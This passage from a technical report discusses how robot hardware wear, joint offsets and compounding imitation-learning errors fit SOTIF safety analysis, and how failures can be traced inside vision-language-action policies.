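which is enough to knock a bottle over instead of gripping its neck. A camera 1 metre from a table that tilts by 1 degree has a similar effect, because everything on the table seems to have moved by about 17 millimetres.

Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier examples breaks a bottle because one joint is offset by 1 degree, and its service manual allows 1.5 degrees. A technician would find nothing to repair. The SOTIF team may never have tested for offsets, because ISO 21448 leaves faults to functional safety. The functional-safety team may not have tested for them either, because the joint was within its limits.

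### The maintenance limit as a boundary

The offset could be called a fault because the robot no longer matches the machine the developers tested. Functional safety already has methods for this, such as diagnostics and failure-rate estimates, and recalibrating a joint usually takes less work than retraining a policy. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" for extra joint friction as well as for completely locked joints.

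The argument for calling it a triggering condition is that every part is still within its permitted range, and a more tolerant policy would have picked up the bottle. The functional insufficiency is then the policy's low tolerance, and the offset activates it. ISO gives this reading some support, since the ODD can include conditions of the automated system itself, and a trigger can consist of several conditions that develop gradually, as wear does. Calling a worn gear a fault might also leave it outside both standards, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 lets developers consider the performance limits of mechanical parts where these matter to SOTIF.

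The standard doesn't settle the question, and it acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. This report proposes treating a deviation within the maintenance limits as a condition the policy must tolerate, and a deviation outside them as a fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives compatible advice for fleets. It recommends checking each robot's camera, tool and force sensor against stated tolerances, and validating the whole configuration of hardware and software together.

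The rule works only if the limits come from tests of the policy. A gear manufacturer may accept 1.5 degrees of error when the policy can handle only 0.5. The developers can then retrain the policy, or lower the limit to 0.5 degrees and recalibrate more often. Someone also has to be able to measure the deviation to check that the robot is within the limit.

### Offsets injected into real arms

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of joint error on real two-armed robots. With an actuation bias, the joint stops slightly away from the commanded angle, and its encoder, the sensor that measures the angle, reports the actual angle. With an encoder offset, the joint also stops in the wrong place, but the encoder reports the commanded angle. Proprioception then looks the same as in training, so only the cameras can reveal the error.

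The four tasks, such as putting a cap on a marker, required precision. Each task had 20 runs per kind of error, each with a different random offset, and the robot had up to six attempts per run. The policy succeeded in 88.8 percent of runs without offsets, 7.5 percent with an actuation bias, and 5 percent with an encoder offset. Retrying rarely helped, because the policy had no memory of its earlier failures.

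Extra training on recordings made with offsets raised these rates only to 10 and 15 percent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then added a network that turns the video, joint readings and commands from a failed attempt into a correction for the next one. With one failed attempt as input, the rates rose to 45 and 46 percent. When the network combined all the earlier attempts in a run, the rates reached 72.5 and 75 percent.

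These are large effects on real hardware, but the researchers added the offsets deliberately. The results also pool offsets of different sizes, so they don't show the offset at which the policy begins to fail, which is needed to set a maintenance limit. And the robot has to fail before it can adapt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuitable where a first failure could do irreversible damage, as with a glass bottle.

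### Why a second robot of the same model may fail

Differences between real robots can be just as harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues moved a ring-assembly policy to two new workstations without calibrating them, and its success rate fell from 95 percent to 70 percent on one and 10 percent on the other. *SPACE* (2026) describes a policy that learned from 50 demonstrations to lift a box onto a desk. It succeeded in 98 percent of attempts on the arm used for the demonstrations, but in 18 percent on another arm of the same model with the same controller. *SPACE* suggests wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension as causes.

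One likely reason is that the demonstrations contain corrections for the first robot's errors. If that robot's arm sags by 5 millimetres, the person steering it learns to aim 5 millimetres high, and the policy copies those commands. A second arm that runs the same policy but doesn't sag will end up 5 millimetres too high.

If the maintenance manual allows the shoulder to be off by half a degree either way, the training robot's may be half a degree too high and the customer's half a degree too low. Both robots pass inspection, but their shoulders differ by a full degree, which shifts the hand by 12 millimetres. Developers should therefore measure the robots that supplied the training data and set the maintenance limits relative to them.

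Testing on one robot is also not enough. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 60 trials per task on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. Each robot or hardware version needs separate results because *Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide a decline on one version of a gripper.

Ageing doesn't always degrade a robot's performance. *AutoEval* (2025) describes an automated test station whose results barely changed after more than two months of use. The VLA OpenVLA first succeeded in 39, 48 and 4 of 50 runs on each of three tasks, and later in 40, 46 and 1. The paper partly attributes this stability to controllers that limited the forces on the joints. The arms also rested for 20 minutes every six hours so that their motors could cool.

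### Simulated ageing and a year-old arm

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboStress, a simulated stress test that adds friction, backlash (play in the gears), flexible joints and errors in how the arm compensates for gravity. The table gives success rates in percent for two VLAs on the LIBERO tasks.

| Scenario | What changed | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
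| Normal | Nothing | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Heat, gears | Backlash grows during the run | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Worn elbow | Friction, backlash and flexibility in one joint | 55.6 | 43.9 |
| Heat, friction | Friction grows during the run | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Heavy load | Gravity errors and flexibility while holding an object | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| Worn shoulder | Friction, backlash and flexibility in three joints | 43.9 | 34.5 |
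| Worn gears | Friction and backlash in all joints | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| Worn gears and bearings | Friction, backlash and flexibility in all joints | 29.5 | 23.0 |

Wear in every joint did the most harm and growing backlash did the least, but this ranking depends on the chosen severity. Full wear doubled the friction, multiplied the backlash by 15 and cut the stiffness to a fifth. In the larger joints, that much backlash is about 0.75 degrees, or up to 9 millimetres at a reach of 0.7 metres. When Lee and colleagues applied each effect to π0 separately, gravity errors reduced success the most, to 21.1 percent, followed by friction, at 36.8 percent.

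The effect also depends on which joint is affected. In simulations by Jo and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 percent of normal runs. Raising friction to 150 times its normal level reduced success to 9.6 percent when applied to the fourth joint, but only to 87.9 percent when applied to the sixth. Friction doesn't put any position out of reach, so the failures came from how the arm moved. A version of π0.5 trained to withstand noise in its commands did no better on average, so robustness to noisy commands is poor evidence of robustness to wear.

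The evidence from a naturally worn arm is much less alarming. Lee and colleagues ran each model 100 times on a new Piper arm and 100 times on one that had been in use for a year. π0.5 succeeded in 43 percent of runs on both arms, while π0 succeeded in 40 percent on the new arm and 38 percent on the old one. The gap between commanded and actual motion was also similar, so a new robot is not necessarily accurate. But each arm had a policy fine-tuned on its own demonstrations, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy moves from a new arm to an old one, or stays on one arm as that arm ages.

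For the heavy load, Lee and colleagues adjusted their model until it matched a real arm carrying 1 kilogram of weights. They report no such comparison for the ageing scenarios, so those are better for identifying possible causes of failure than for predicting how often a worn robot will fail.

Their remedy uses the gap between commanded and measured motion. If a joint moves 8 units when the policy commands 10, the software trains part of the policy to command 12 next time. On the real arms, this raised π0.5's success to 76 and 74 percent. But the policy keeps changing during use, so the version running after a month is no longer the one the developers validated. The method also cannot detect an encoder offset, because the encoder readings then show no gap.

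### Heat, current and voltage

*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) presents TeAR, a method that corrects a policy's commands without changing the policy. TeAR reads each joint's temperature, motor current and supply voltage, and a small network then strengthens, weakens or shifts the commands. When all the readings are normal, the commands pass through unchanged, which makes this approach easier to validate.

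In simulation, five policies for lifting a cube averaged 97 percent success in normal conditions. The rate fell to 49 percent with hot joints, 43 with low voltage and 27 with motors near their current limit. TeAR raised these averages to 75, 57 and 57 percent, although it made two of the five policies 5 to 6 percentage points worse at low voltage. In the simulation, a joint loses strength steadily from 43 °C and has 5 percent left at 75 °C. Sagar and Senanayake did not fit this curve to any real motor. When they tested TeAR with other curves, average success rose only from 25.6 to 31.8 percent, and the uncertainty range for the gain narrowly included zero.

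They also heated a real arm by working it under load. It lifted the cube in all 20 trials when cool, in 15 with the shoulder above 50 °C, and in 14 with the shoulder and wrist above 50 °C. This drop is fairly good evidence that heat within a motor's working range can be a triggering condition. TeAR raised both lower counts to 17, but a gain of two or three trials is weak evidence that it helps.

Sagar and Senanayake also cite a sharp drop in OpenVLA-OFT's success on two-armed tasks between training and a new test some weeks later. The model's developers blamed suspected wear in a few joints.

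### Why random degradation in training is not enough

One remedy for wear is to train with randomly weakened joints, as domain randomization does with friction and mass. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested this in simulation. Each weakened joint carried out only 70, 50, 30 or 0 percent of its command. One policy was trained without degradation and a second with it. A third also received an estimate of each joint's strength. A network called HealthNet calculated this estimate from the last ten observations and actions.

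| Robot and task | Measure | Normal training | Random degradation | Random degradation and joint estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | Reward | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | Reward | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | Success | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda arm, opening a drawer | Success | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

The second and third policies had the same training budget, so the benefit came mainly from knowing the state of the joints. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a joint is equally likely to have full strength or half strength, and the policy wants a movement of size m. With strength h, a command a produces the movement ha. A policy that doesn't know h can minimise its average squared error only with the compromise

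a = m · E[h] / E[h²] = m · 0.75 / 0.625 = 1.2m.

The healthy joint then moves 20 percent too far and the weak one 40 percent too little. A policy with access to h can command m for the healthy joint and 2m for the weak one, which produces the correct motion in both cases, provided the motor can deliver it.

Sagar and Senanayake similarly found that further training with domain randomization gave their test policy no average gain under stress, while TeAR added 18 percentage points. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training with random noise in the commands raised π0.5's average by 2 points and lowered π0's by 2, but such noise is a poor imitation of wear.

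The results from Zhang, Wang and Zuo probably overstate the benefit for ordinary wear, because they include disabled joints, which are faults under the proposed rule, and legged robots with up to eight weakened joints. Cassie's reward was 42 percent higher than with normal training when one or two joints were weakened, and ten times as high when six to eight were weakened. The rewards also don't show how often the robots fell.

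Giving a policy information about the state of the robot's joints can't restore missing strength. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), the success rate on some tasks stayed at zero when either of two joints was severely weakened, whether or not the policy had this information.

### What the robot can measure about itself

Most standard servo motors already report temperature, current and voltage at every control step. Other states are harder to detect.

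| State | What can reveal it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hot motor | Temperature sensor | The reading doesn't show how much strength is left |
| Low battery | Supply voltage | It may drop only under load |
| Friction or actuation bias | Gap between commanded and measured angle | A heavy object can look the same |
| Backlash | Encoder on the output side of the gears | An encoder on the motor side misses it |
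| Encoder offset | Camera, or contact with a fixed reference point | The joint's own reading looks normal |
| Shifted camera | Image of a fixed marker | Something may cover the marker |
| Worn fingertips | Inspection or a test grip | The joint sensors may show no change |

A policy or monitor can use the first three rows continuously. The others need extra hardware or a scheduled check, and the robot could drift outside its limits between scheduled checks.

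### Testing up to the maintenance limits

Hardware conditions are easier to list than paraphrases because a service manual already contains many of them, often with numbers. Developers can turn each limit in the manual into an entry, such as "shoulder offset of 0.5 degrees" or "motor at 60 °C". They should list each joint separately because the effect of friction varied so much between joints.

Testing then shows whether the policy tolerates those limits. Instead of waiting for wear, developers can use software to add a growing offset to a healthy real arm and record the offset at which the policy starts to fail. They should repeat this on a second robot and also test hardware conditions in combination with loads, because a hot motor has less spare torque when the robot is lifting a full bottle.

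Limits on temperature and voltage can stop a robot before it gets too weak to do its task, whatever the policy does. But the layer that limits harm often relies on the same hardware as the policy. If software keeps the hand 10 millimetres from a glass shelf, a 1-degree encoder offset can bring the hand into contact while the distance calculated from the joint readings still looks safe. A monitor that uses only those readings would miss the error, so the robot needs an independent check, such as touching a fixed reference point before each shift.

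## Are states caused by the policy's own errors triggering conditions?

A policy's own errors can lead a robot into unfamiliar states, even when nothing unusual happens around it. Suppose an arm is fitting a peg into a hole, and the policy moves the gripper 1 mm too far to the left. The next camera image then differs slightly from the demonstrations, so the next action is a little worse and moves the gripper further off target. Eventually the robot is in an out-of-distribution state, one unlike those in its training data, and its actions may have little to do with the task.

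If the error grows by 20 percent a step, after 20 steps it reaches

1 mm × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 mm.

At 50 commands a second, this takes 0.4 seconds. An engineer who later looked for a triggering condition would find nothing unusual about the peg, the table or the lighting.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

Researchers call this process compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a state the demonstrator visited, and T the number of steps. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε. In the worst case, the demonstrations contain nothing like what follows, and every later action is wrong too, up to T of them. The expected number of wrong actions is then at most

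T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001, this gives 10 wrong actions in a 100-step task and 40 in a 200-step task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, there would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track it could fall off. When they trained it only on a human's laps, extra laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

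1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In theory, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. If a glass bottle is already falling, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

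### When actions are continuous

These bounds count each action as right or wrong. That suits the buttons of a game, but it makes a joint command of 10.01 degrees wrong if the demonstrator's was 10.00. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a policy can get very close to the demonstrator's actions and still match none of them. In that case ε is 1, and the bound T²ε is useless.

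They prove that the growth can be exponential. For some tasks of H steps, the error during execution is at least about 1.05^H times the smallest achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result rests on four assumptions:

- The system is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, so the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially.
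- The expert is smooth and deterministic, which means that similar states get similar actions and the same state always gets the same one.
- The learned policy is equally simple. It reacts smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness is the same in every state.
- The learner has only the expert's demonstrations and does not know the dynamics.

A policy's own corrections can make errors grow, even in a system that damps them. The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look the same, but the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other.

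A simpler example from the same paper, with an unstable system, makes the dilemma easier to follow. The error x changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = ξρx_t + u_t,

where u is the policy's correction, ρ is greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The learner does not know which. With ρ = 1.2 and no correction, the error grows by 20 percent a step, as in the peg example. The correction u = −1.2x removes it at once if ξ is +1. If ξ is −1, the same correction multiplies the error by 2.4 each time, and 1 mm becomes 33 mm after four steps. For small errors, any smooth rule behaves like u = kx. Whatever k is, the error grows by at least 20 percent a step for one of the two signs.

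A richer policy can keep the error small. It can alternate between −1.2x and +1.2x, one of which must cancel the error, so a 1 mm error never exceeds 2.4 mm. It can also choose the sign at random at each step, or base it on the result of the last correction. In simulations of a stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that generate actions from random noise, as some VLAs do, drifted less than plain imitation, and that action chunks reduced the drift further. The plain policy drifted more as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a robot will stay on course.

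If the system may be unstable without the expert, the growth can be as fast as 2^H, and no policy or learning method can avoid it using ordinary demonstrations alone. The alternating trick fails here because the proof uses systems with many dimensions. Learning from demonstrations that cover a wide range of states does avoid this growth. Both theorems concern the worst case, so they show that such tasks exist but don't establish whether fitting a peg is one of them.

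### What chunks and noisy demonstrations achieve

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study two remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries it out before the policy replans. During a chunk, the policy makes no new corrections that could build on earlier ones, and any existing error shrinks if the system is stable. If the chunk is long enough, the total error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. Predicting a chunk but replanning after one action is not enough.

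The condition is that the system is stable without the policy. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues argue that an arm whose commands are target hand positions meets it, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the hand towards the target. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, does not meet it, and chunking ruined its performance. This is a reason to doubt that long chunks would suit a walking policy.

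The other remedy is to add random noise to the robot's movements while the expert demonstrates, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. With half of the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the task's length, even if the system is unstable without the expert. This doesn't contradict the theorem about unstable systems, because the noise changes the demonstrations. The proof assumes that the expert recovers from small disturbances and that the dynamics are smooth, which they are not when a peg hits a rim. On HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, without repeatedly querying the expert.

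*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates for chunking and for delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. The table shows success in percent on simulated tasks, with the best chunk length and delay.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed policy |
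|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Tool Hang (precise insertion) | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

Delayed policies did better than chunks on LIBERO-90 and captured about half of the gain from chunking on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from using older observations, made when the robot had drifted less. Part of the gain has another cause. Demonstrators often pause, for example before they pull a drawer open, and a policy that reacts only to the current image has no information about how long the robot has already waited.

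The stability condition may not hold as widely as the theory of chunking requires. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a single error of typical size to a command at thousands of points in 12 simulated manipulation tasks, then tracked the deviation for 24 steps. Without replanning, the fitted trend showed the deviation at least halving in no more than 5.5 percent of states in any task, and at least doubling in 3 to 31 percent, depending on the task. In the remaining states, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify. When the policy replanned at every step, deviations often stopped growing but rarely shrank. Chunking clearly improves success on several of these tasks, so damping is probably not the only reason it helps.

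In the measurements from a simple lifting task, about one state in 20 had a fitted growth rate of at least 20 percent a step, while the median was 1.5 percent. The growth came mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. A drift from 1 mm to 38 mm is therefore possible but unusual.

### What a chunk costs

A robot that carries out a half-second chunk of actions cannot respond to a slip or a person until the chunk ends. In that time, a dropped bottle can fall 1.2 metres, more than the height of a kitchen worktop, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 centimetres. A delayed policy is no better, because it bases all of its actions on old images.

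Developers can limit this drawback by using the shortest action chunk that keeps the robot on course. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues expect little benefit from longer chunks. A separate, faster check should also be able to interrupt a chunk when it detects a slip or a person.

### What triggered the jam?

Suppose the policy lowers the peg 2 mm off centre, and the peg catches on the rim, tilts and jams. None of the demonstrations included a jammed peg, and the policy keeps pushing until the peg snaps and a piece flies at someone nearby. ISO 21448 was not written for such a case, and there are at least three ways to apply its terms.

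One option is to call the small outside disturbance that began the drift the triggering condition. This fits the definitions that allow only external conditions, and it works well if someone knocked the table by 2 mm, because a test can repeat the knock. But if the error grew by 20 percent a step, a disturbance of 0.05 mm would have been enough 20 steps earlier. A passing trolley or a reflection could have caused it, or there may have been no outside disturbance, because many policies generate their actions partly from random noise. Nobody can list all of these causes, and the next jam will probably begin with a different one.

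Another option is to treat the robot's own state as part of the scenario, so that the trigger is "peg 2 mm off centre at the rim". ISO's note on tyre pressure partly supports this. This option also fits the wider definition proposed earlier for robots, because the peg would not jam if it were centred and everything else stayed the same. A single entry then covers every cause of the offset.

This reading has no natural stopping point. A jammed peg is a state, and so is a peg that is about to jam. Developers could blame every failure on the moment before it and fill the list with entries that don't help explain the failures. A reasonable rule is to go back to the last state from which a competent operator could still finish the task or stop safely. If the peg is resting on the rim, an operator can lift it and try again, but it is too late once the peg has snapped. STEAM's error sequences also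 trace such chains over time, but they cover errors within one element of the system, while this chain also includes the peg and the hole.

The remaining option is to treat the lack of recovery as the problem, whatever began the drift. This identifies what to repair. In Ross and colleagues' experiments with the game Super Mario Bros., a program trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so the program had never learned what to do right next to one. But "lack of recovery" is too vague to test until someone specifies which state the robot has to recover from.

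In ISO's terms, a lack of recovery is a functional insufficiency, and a displaced peg can be the triggering condition that activates it, so the two readings are compatible. For robots, this report proposes recording both the insufficiency and the triggering condition, along with any identifiable outside disturbance.

### Starting trials from displaced states

The test follows directly from the entry. The tester places the peg 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm off centre, in several directions and with different tilts, and lets the policy continue from there. Each trial records whether the policy recovers, stops or keeps pushing. The overall risk of a jam is

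P(jam) = Σ P(d) · P(jam | d),

where d is the displacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peg arrives 2 mm off in one insertion in 50 and jams in 60 percent of the trials that start there. This displacement then causes a jam in 1.2 percent of insertions. The tester would need about 1,500 ordinary insertions to observe 30 such arrivals, but can set up 30 displaced starts directly.

P(d) has to come from recordings of the policy at work, because a workplace survey can show how often a floor is wet but not how often this policy misplaces a peg. Both factors can change after retraining.

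Starting a test from rest also leaves out the arm's speed and the rest of the current action chunk, so testers should also add offsets during some runs, as Goyal did. Goyal also trained networks to predict, from camera images and joint readings, where an error would grow if the robot did not replan. Given one state where errors grew and one where they shrank, the networks ranked them correctly in 63 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task. These predictions could help testers decide where to displace the robot first.

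The LIBERO-Plus results for changed starting poses already suggest that displaced starts expose real weaknesses.

### Listing positions instead of causes

Developers who list triggers in advance can go through a task phase by phase and ask where the robot could be slightly out of position, such as with a peg on the rim, a bottle held near its edge, or a foot partly over a step. This list is much shorter than a list of everything that could have caused those positions. It doesn't show how large an offset the policy tolerates, so these entries depend on testing even more than entries like wet floors or heavy bottles do.

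Limiting harm works particularly well for the peg, because a cap on the pushing force prevents the snap whether the drift began with a trolley, a reflection or random noise. An action-consistency monitor such as STAC might miss the jam if the policy's actions stay consistent while it pushes. A force cap doesn't help a humanoid that has already leaned too far, so its developers still have to find out how large a lean the policy can correct.

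## Can the weakness be located inside an end-to-end policy?

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot for water and it picks up the drain cleaner beside the water bottle. The network may have confused the two bottles, the word "water" may have had no effect on its choice, or the arm may have aimed at the water and missed. The first problem would call for better training images, the second for demonstrations with several possible targets on the same shelf, and the third for recalibrating the arm. A video of the failure may not show which repair is needed.

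SOTIF analysis depends on distinguishing the elements of a system, because ISO 21448 traces many hazards to an insufficiency in one of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of an object detector that misses too many obstacles. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists typical wrong outputs of such elements, including missed objects, "ghost" objects and incorrect predictions of where others will move. Engineers can check each of these outputs because a separate module produces it. A policy trained as one network may have only layers of numbers between its inputs and its actions, which would leave engineers no such outputs to check.

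### Replacing features in a failing run

One way to search those layers is to replace some of the numbers, called features, and check whether the behaviour recovers. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this for paraphrased instructions:

1. Run the policy with the standard instruction and save its features at every layer.
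2. Run it with a paraphrase, keeping the image, the robot's state and any random noise the same.
3. In the second run, overwrite the features at one layer with the saved ones and let the rest of the network continue.
4. Measure how much closer the actions get to those of the first run.

The score is

recovery = 1 − d(replaced, standard) / d(paraphrase, standard),

where d is the average distance between the predicted action chunks. A score of 1 means that the replacement removed the whole difference.

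In VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with a separate action network, replacing the instruction features just before the last action block removed 96.8 percent of the difference and raised success with paraphrases from 60 to 96 percent. When Yin and Zhang inserted features from a different task instead, the actions shifted towards that task.

They conclude that the correct task is still represented inside the network and that the action network mishandles it. The replacement alone doesn't prove this, because the saved features already contain the correct task. The replacement shows only that the last block works when it receives familiar features.

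Another of their experiments is better evidence. They compared standard and paraphrased instructions for eight tasks and found 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifted the features. When they removed those directions from the features of two other tasks, success with paraphrases rose from 55 to 90 percent in 20 runs. The removal added no information about the task, so the information must already have been present in a form that the action network could not use. When they removed 32 random directions instead, the actions were as far off as before.

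The result doesn't carry over to other models. The best single-layer replacement recovered only 10.5 percent of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3 percent in π0.5, so neither has one obvious place to repair. These low scores may also depend on which features are replaced. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that replacing only the last token's features in vision-language models left 90 to 98 percent of outputs unchanged, while replacing the whole sequence had a very different effect.

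Even in VLA-Adapter, the layer where a replacement works doesn't reliably show what needs retraining. When Yin and Zhang retrained only the last block, the policy succeeded in 34 percent of paraphrased runs, compared with 56 percent for the unmodified policy. They got better results by giving the robot's vision-language model a fixed, neutral sentence, encoding the real instruction with a separate text model that receives no images, and retraining the whole action network. This raised success from 46.8 to 70.9 percent on 4,092 paraphrased runs, without any paraphrases in training. When they added the text model but left the old path in place, success barely changed, at 47.3 percent.

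The test on a real arm is less informative. The original policy failed all 30 trials with the standard instructions, so the test couldn't show how much the paraphrases lowered performance. The redesigned policy succeeded in 50 percent of trials with standard wording and 40 percent with paraphrases, but it never completed three of the six tasks.

Replacing features one layer at a time is slow, so researchers often use gradients to estimate each replacement's effect instead. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared these estimates with the measured effects in two VLAs. The correlation was 0.95 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 for π0.5. When they reversed a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", the estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign, so a developer who relied on it could end up investigating the wrong layers.

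Wulff and Cangelosi used recorded demonstrations, so they measured changes in predicted actions but not in what a robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an internal feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it has the same effect when the policy carries out the task. This is the right standard for a safety argument, and Yin and Zhang's replacement in VLA-Adapter meets it.

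### Reading out actions layer by layer

A second method reads the features without changing them. The last step of a policy converts the final layer's features into actions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied this step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the robot would do if the computation ended there. They then changed the instruction and measured how much each layer's predicted actions shifted.

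They used this method to investigate a failure much like the drain-cleaner example. In a scene with several reachable objects, they asked the robot for a different object from the one paired with that scene in training. Across four policies in simulation, the robot still went for the object from training in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. On real robots, π0.5 did so in 81 percent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94 percent.

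The instruction did affect the network's intermediate actions. Naming another object in the scene changed them more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. Simple classifiers could also identify the requested object from the instruction features almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, since the features come from an instruction that names the object, but it does rule out the explanation that the network loses the word early on.

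Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5's features before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, instructions for the same object had similar features across scenes. Afterwards, features in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. The policy may have learned which object usually goes with which scene, so collecting demonstrations with several targets in each scene might help. But Jiang and colleagues say they have not established a cause, and they did not test a fix.

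The readout may be distorted for earlier layers, because training fits the last step to the final layer. The measure also gives the size of a change but not its direction, so a large change could take the hand towards the requested bottle or towards the edge of the shelf.

### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

If the weakness comes from the training data, the next step is to find which demonstrations caused it. The direct test is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and measure its success again. Testing each of 150 demonstrations this way takes 150 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, which is why *TUCO* (2026) uses them to select simulated demonstrations.

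Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted the method to robots. If J is the policy's expected score and there are n demonstrations, removing demonstration ξ changes J by about

ΔJ ≈ (1/n) · ∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ).

ℓ(ξ) is the training error on that demonstration, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ)/n estimates how the weights would change if the demonstration were removed, and multiplying by ∇J gives the estimated change in the score.

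Nobody can calculate J exactly, because it depends on the physics of the task. Agia and colleagues therefore run the policy and give each success a score of 1 and each failure a score of −1. For every action in those runs, they estimate which demonstrations made it more likely. Demonstrations that mostly made the actions in failed runs more likely rank low, and the developers remove them and retrain the policy.

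In one test, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding and the rest used pick-and-place. Agia and colleagues then changed the distribution of mass inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to any camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. They used 25 runs to select demonstrations for retraining, and the retrained policy used pick-and-place more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials.

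In another test, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. When a second book lay on top, the robot was supposed to pull the lower one out vertically, but it often pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. An earlier method that compares states from successful and failed runs identified the stacked book as the cause. The influence scores identified demonstrations that combined horizontal pulling with a white background, and removing such demonstrations raised the success rate from 44 to 84 percent. The triggering condition was the white background combined with the stacked book, and the insufficiency came from an accidental link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulling in the training data.

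Agia presents this method as a diagnostic tool in the thesis that also covers runtime monitors. Its scores are noisy when there are few runs, and the harder simulated tasks needed 50 to 100 runs before the ranking settled. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. The method also ignores interactions between demonstrations, and a person still has to work out what the low-ranked ones have in common. Removing demonstrations could not have taught the policy pick-and-place if nobody had demonstrated it.

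### Building the policy from separate parts

Developers can also design the policy so that each part has a known function. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, w²VLA, which separates where to act from what to do. A frozen vision-language model marks the named object on a heatmap of the camera image. The action network receives the heatmap first, then the skill, such as "rotate". The paper suggests a third part, not yet built, that would determine how to adapt the movement to an object's shape.

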